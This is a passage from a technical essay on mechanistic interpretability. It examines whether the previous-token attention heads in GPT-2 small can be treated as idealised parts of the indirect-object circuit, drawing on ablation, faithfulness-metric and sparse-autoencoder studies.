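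Other things change besides the order of the names. In these templates, "and" always follows the first name and a verb always follows the second, and L2H2 may attend back more strongly from "and" than from verbs. The first name is also closer to the start, where fewer tokens compete for attention. An idealised head with the slope mechanism described for L2H2, a slope of 0.66 and no attention to the current token would give the previous token 66 per cent at position 2 and 52 per cent at position 4. That difference is probably too small to explain the result alone. Sentences with lists of three names, or with the names further into the text, would help separate these explanations.

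Treating L2H2 as the deciding head also poses a problem. If it records "Mary" more strongly when "Mary" comes first, the induction heads should detect the repeated "Mary" more easily, and the model should suppress the right answer. Yet GPT-2 does better when the right answer comes first. Either some other effect of word order must outweigh L2H2's bias, or L2H2 does something besides its assigned role. The uneven attention is still good evidence against the destination claim for L2H2, however it affects the answer.

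### How far dependence depends on the test

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces. The original figure of 87 per cent is specific to one method, in which the researchers replaced whole heads' outputs with averages, except at the positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections between heads, which matches the circuit's definition more closely, and the median score was well over 100 per cent. Using values from a different sentence instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did making the replacements at every position.

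A circuit's score depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98 per cent, but the average of the two ratios is 538 per cent. The original study used the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely around it, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. That circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

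L2H2 and L4H11 may still matter, but a claim that a circuit depends on either head should specify what replaced the head's output, at which positions, and whether the result is an average. Miller and colleagues also found higher scores when the subject's name came first. L2H2's preference for the first name might contribute to that, but they did not test the head separately.

A dependence claim is also specific to one set of weights. He et al. compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the indirect-object task. By one criterion, GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while each of the others needed two. These heads act at the end of the sentence, so the result does not show whether previous-token heads vary as much. But it is a good reason to retest a head's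 label before applying it to another model.

Later work often reuses the labels that earlier studies gave to heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes the roles in the indirect-object circuit as settled and uses them to test a theory about how networks respond to damage. This is reasonable, because the prediction depends mainly on which layers the heads are in, and using someone else's circuit prevents the researchers from picking components that suit the theory. A study that relied on L2H2 always attending to the previous token would need to check that first.

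### Forcing heads into a fixed pattern

One can test an idealisation directly by imposing it. Two older studies did something close to this, but neither tested the previous-token heads of a trained language model.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer models on sequences of two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image to classify. The third image matches one of the first two, so the model has to find the match and copy its label. During normal training, the loss plateaus while the model guesses between the two labels, then drops suddenly as induction heads form.

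In one experiment, the researchers fixed a first-layer head's attention to a perfect previous-token pattern from the start of training. The plateau and sudden drop remained and had a similar shape. When they also supplied the copying that a previous-token head performs, the drop became much sharper, taking about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. A perfect pattern is therefore enough for the first step of induction in this task, and learning to attend one place back is not the main cause of the delay.

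That result concerns an imposed pattern, and the heads that formed in normal training were less tidy. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads, each of which was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. The task requires attention from a label back to its image, but not from an image back to the preceding label, and the latter did not emerge reliably. A head in this model can attend to the previous token at the positions that matter for the task and not do so elsewhere. Because images and labels alternate at fixed positions, the experiment cannot show whether such a head distinguishes them by content or by position.

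The same models show that testing dependence only by removing heads can mislead. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads reduced accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point, which would have made nearly all of them look useless. But when the researchers kept only the strongest head, accuracy was still around 98 per cent, and several others also did well on their own.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced attention patterns with constants in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of models that read text in both directions. For each head, they averaged the attention matrix over many texts and used that average for every input. This would not affect a head with a fixed pattern, such as A in the hypothetical pair with equal averages, but B would lose the dependence on words that made it useful.

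Replacing the attention in every head with a constant matrix lowered performance on six tasks by an average of only 8 per cent. Replacing half the heads, starting with those that seemed to depend least on the input, made little difference. About 90 per cent of the constant matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours.

This supports the idea that much attention is close to fixed, but the 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to circuits in language models. Hassid and colleagues froze each model and trained a new classifier on its outputs, and the classifier could adapt to some of the damage. Scores also fell much more on some tasks than on others. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for judging grammaticality fell from 0.47 to 0.31, while the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93. Losses were also larger on predicting masked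 words, the task most of these models were trained on. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models being specialised for that task, but it is also the task most like the one a language model performs.

The shape of the fixed pattern also mattered. When Hassid and colleagues used a simple pattern that decays with distance instead of each head's own average, RoBERTa's score for recognising names fell from 0.89 to 0.77. They did not test previous-token heads separately, so a head could be among the 90 per cent with a diagonal pattern and still have important exceptions.

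### Whether a head has one job

A head that passes all these tests on one task may still do other things elsewhere. One survey used sparse autoencoders to look for the functions of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. These networks learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Each autoencoder was trained on the combined output of the 12 heads in a layer. The researchers estimated how much each head contributed to each feature, then examined the ten features most associated with each head.

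More than 90 per cent of the heads appeared to do at least two unrelated jobs. L4H11 was one of 14 heads whose ten features all seemed to belong together, and every one of L4H11's features fitted the description of a previous-token head. The person reading the features mostly did not know which heads earlier studies had labelled, so this is useful independent support for L4H11's label.

Ten related features are still weak evidence that L4H11 has only one job. The sample is small, and the features were ranked by the size of each head's part in them, which only roughly measures the head's contribution. A single unrelated feature outside these ten could show that the head has another job. The features also describe what the heads write, so they cannot establish how L4H11 computes its attention.

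L2H9, another of the 14, has also been labelled a previous-token head, but its features seemed to concern descriptions of what a person or organisation had done. Both accounts could be right. In "the court ruled", a head that attends from "ruled" to "court" is attending to the previous token and could also help to represent the court's action. Researchers can therefore give the same head different names depending on whether they start from its attention patterns or its outputs.

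### Explanations smaller than a head

If most heads do several jobs, a circuit diagram built from whole heads may divide the model in the wrong places. The same problem came up in the decomposition where recent-token attention was spread over several heads. Two projects from 2025 use units smaller than a head, and they help with different claims.

*Progress on Attention* reports preliminary work at Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, who trained a 100,000-feature substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature detects something at one token and moves it to others using its own weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The single-head features were also harder to interpret.

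Many features combined positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one. A single head's attention pattern cannot do this, because its weights are never negative. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for, but suggest they might detect changes between neighbouring tokens. If so, a previous-token head could help with comparing tokens as well as copying them, and its label would describe only half of the comparison.

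These features reuse the original attention patterns, so they can refine a dependence claim but cannot explain why a head attends where it does. The team also tried to explain the patterns by adding up scores from matched pairs of query and key features. The simplest version did not reproduce the patterns well with a reasonable number of features, and almost all of its success came from about a thousand features involved in induction. The team describes how attention patterns form as its biggest remaining question.

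Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, address that question one prompt at a time. They start from how much more attention a head gives a token than it gives the others on average. If the query is at position $d$ and the token of interest at position $s$, this relative attention is

$$c_{ds} = A_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \ne s} A_{dj}.$$

One method splits a head's QK weights into independent directions and finds the smallest set that accounts for the head's relative attention. It then traces which earlier components wrote into those directions. The sets were consistently small, and intervening on them affected the model's performance. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the circuits found this way performed about as well as those from earlier work.

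This is close to the evidence needed to support the mechanism claim. The method could show whether L2H2's attention from "went" to "John" comes from position vectors, earlier heads or the name itself. Repeating the analysis at "and" could show what changes with the order of the names.

Comparing the previous token with an average token can mislead, because most tokens in a long text are far away and get almost no attention. A slope that favours nearby tokens could therefore account for most of L2H2's relative attention, while the negative self-attention that makes it attend to the previous token rather than the current one might look minor. For a previous-token head, a better comparison is between the previous token and its two neighbours.

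### Whether the ideal head is good enough

The case for idealising a head is that a simple label can be useful without being exact. The label "L4H11 attends one place back" predicts nearly all of the head's attention on random tokens, and it held for both orders of the names. A full description of the head's scores would be much longer and, for most sentences, would predict almost the same attention. In the two-layer model, treating the previous-token head as ideal when forming the keys recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and the head's exceptions explained only a small part of the shortfall.

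The main objection is that small errors can add up along a circuit. The indirect-object circuit has four steps, so if the description of each step were right on 95 per cent of sentences and the errors were independent, all four would be right on only 81 per cent. Parallel heads can reduce this problem. If two heads write the same information and each fails independently on 5 per cent of sentences, both fail on 0.25 per cent.

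Previous-token heads probably do not fail independently. In GPT-2 small, negative self-attention makes several of them fail on the same doubled words, and L4H11's attention pattern also breaks on those words. Redundancy gives little protection against such shared failures, which barely affect an average over ordinary text.

We lose little by treating L4H11 as an ideal previous-token head if we only want to know how GPT-2 usually completes a sentence about John and Mary. But to predict when the circuit will fail, we need to know the exceptions, because failures are likely to occur there. The idealisation is harder to defend for L2H2, even on the original task, because L2H2 treats the two names very differently. A diagram that gives both heads the same label hides this.
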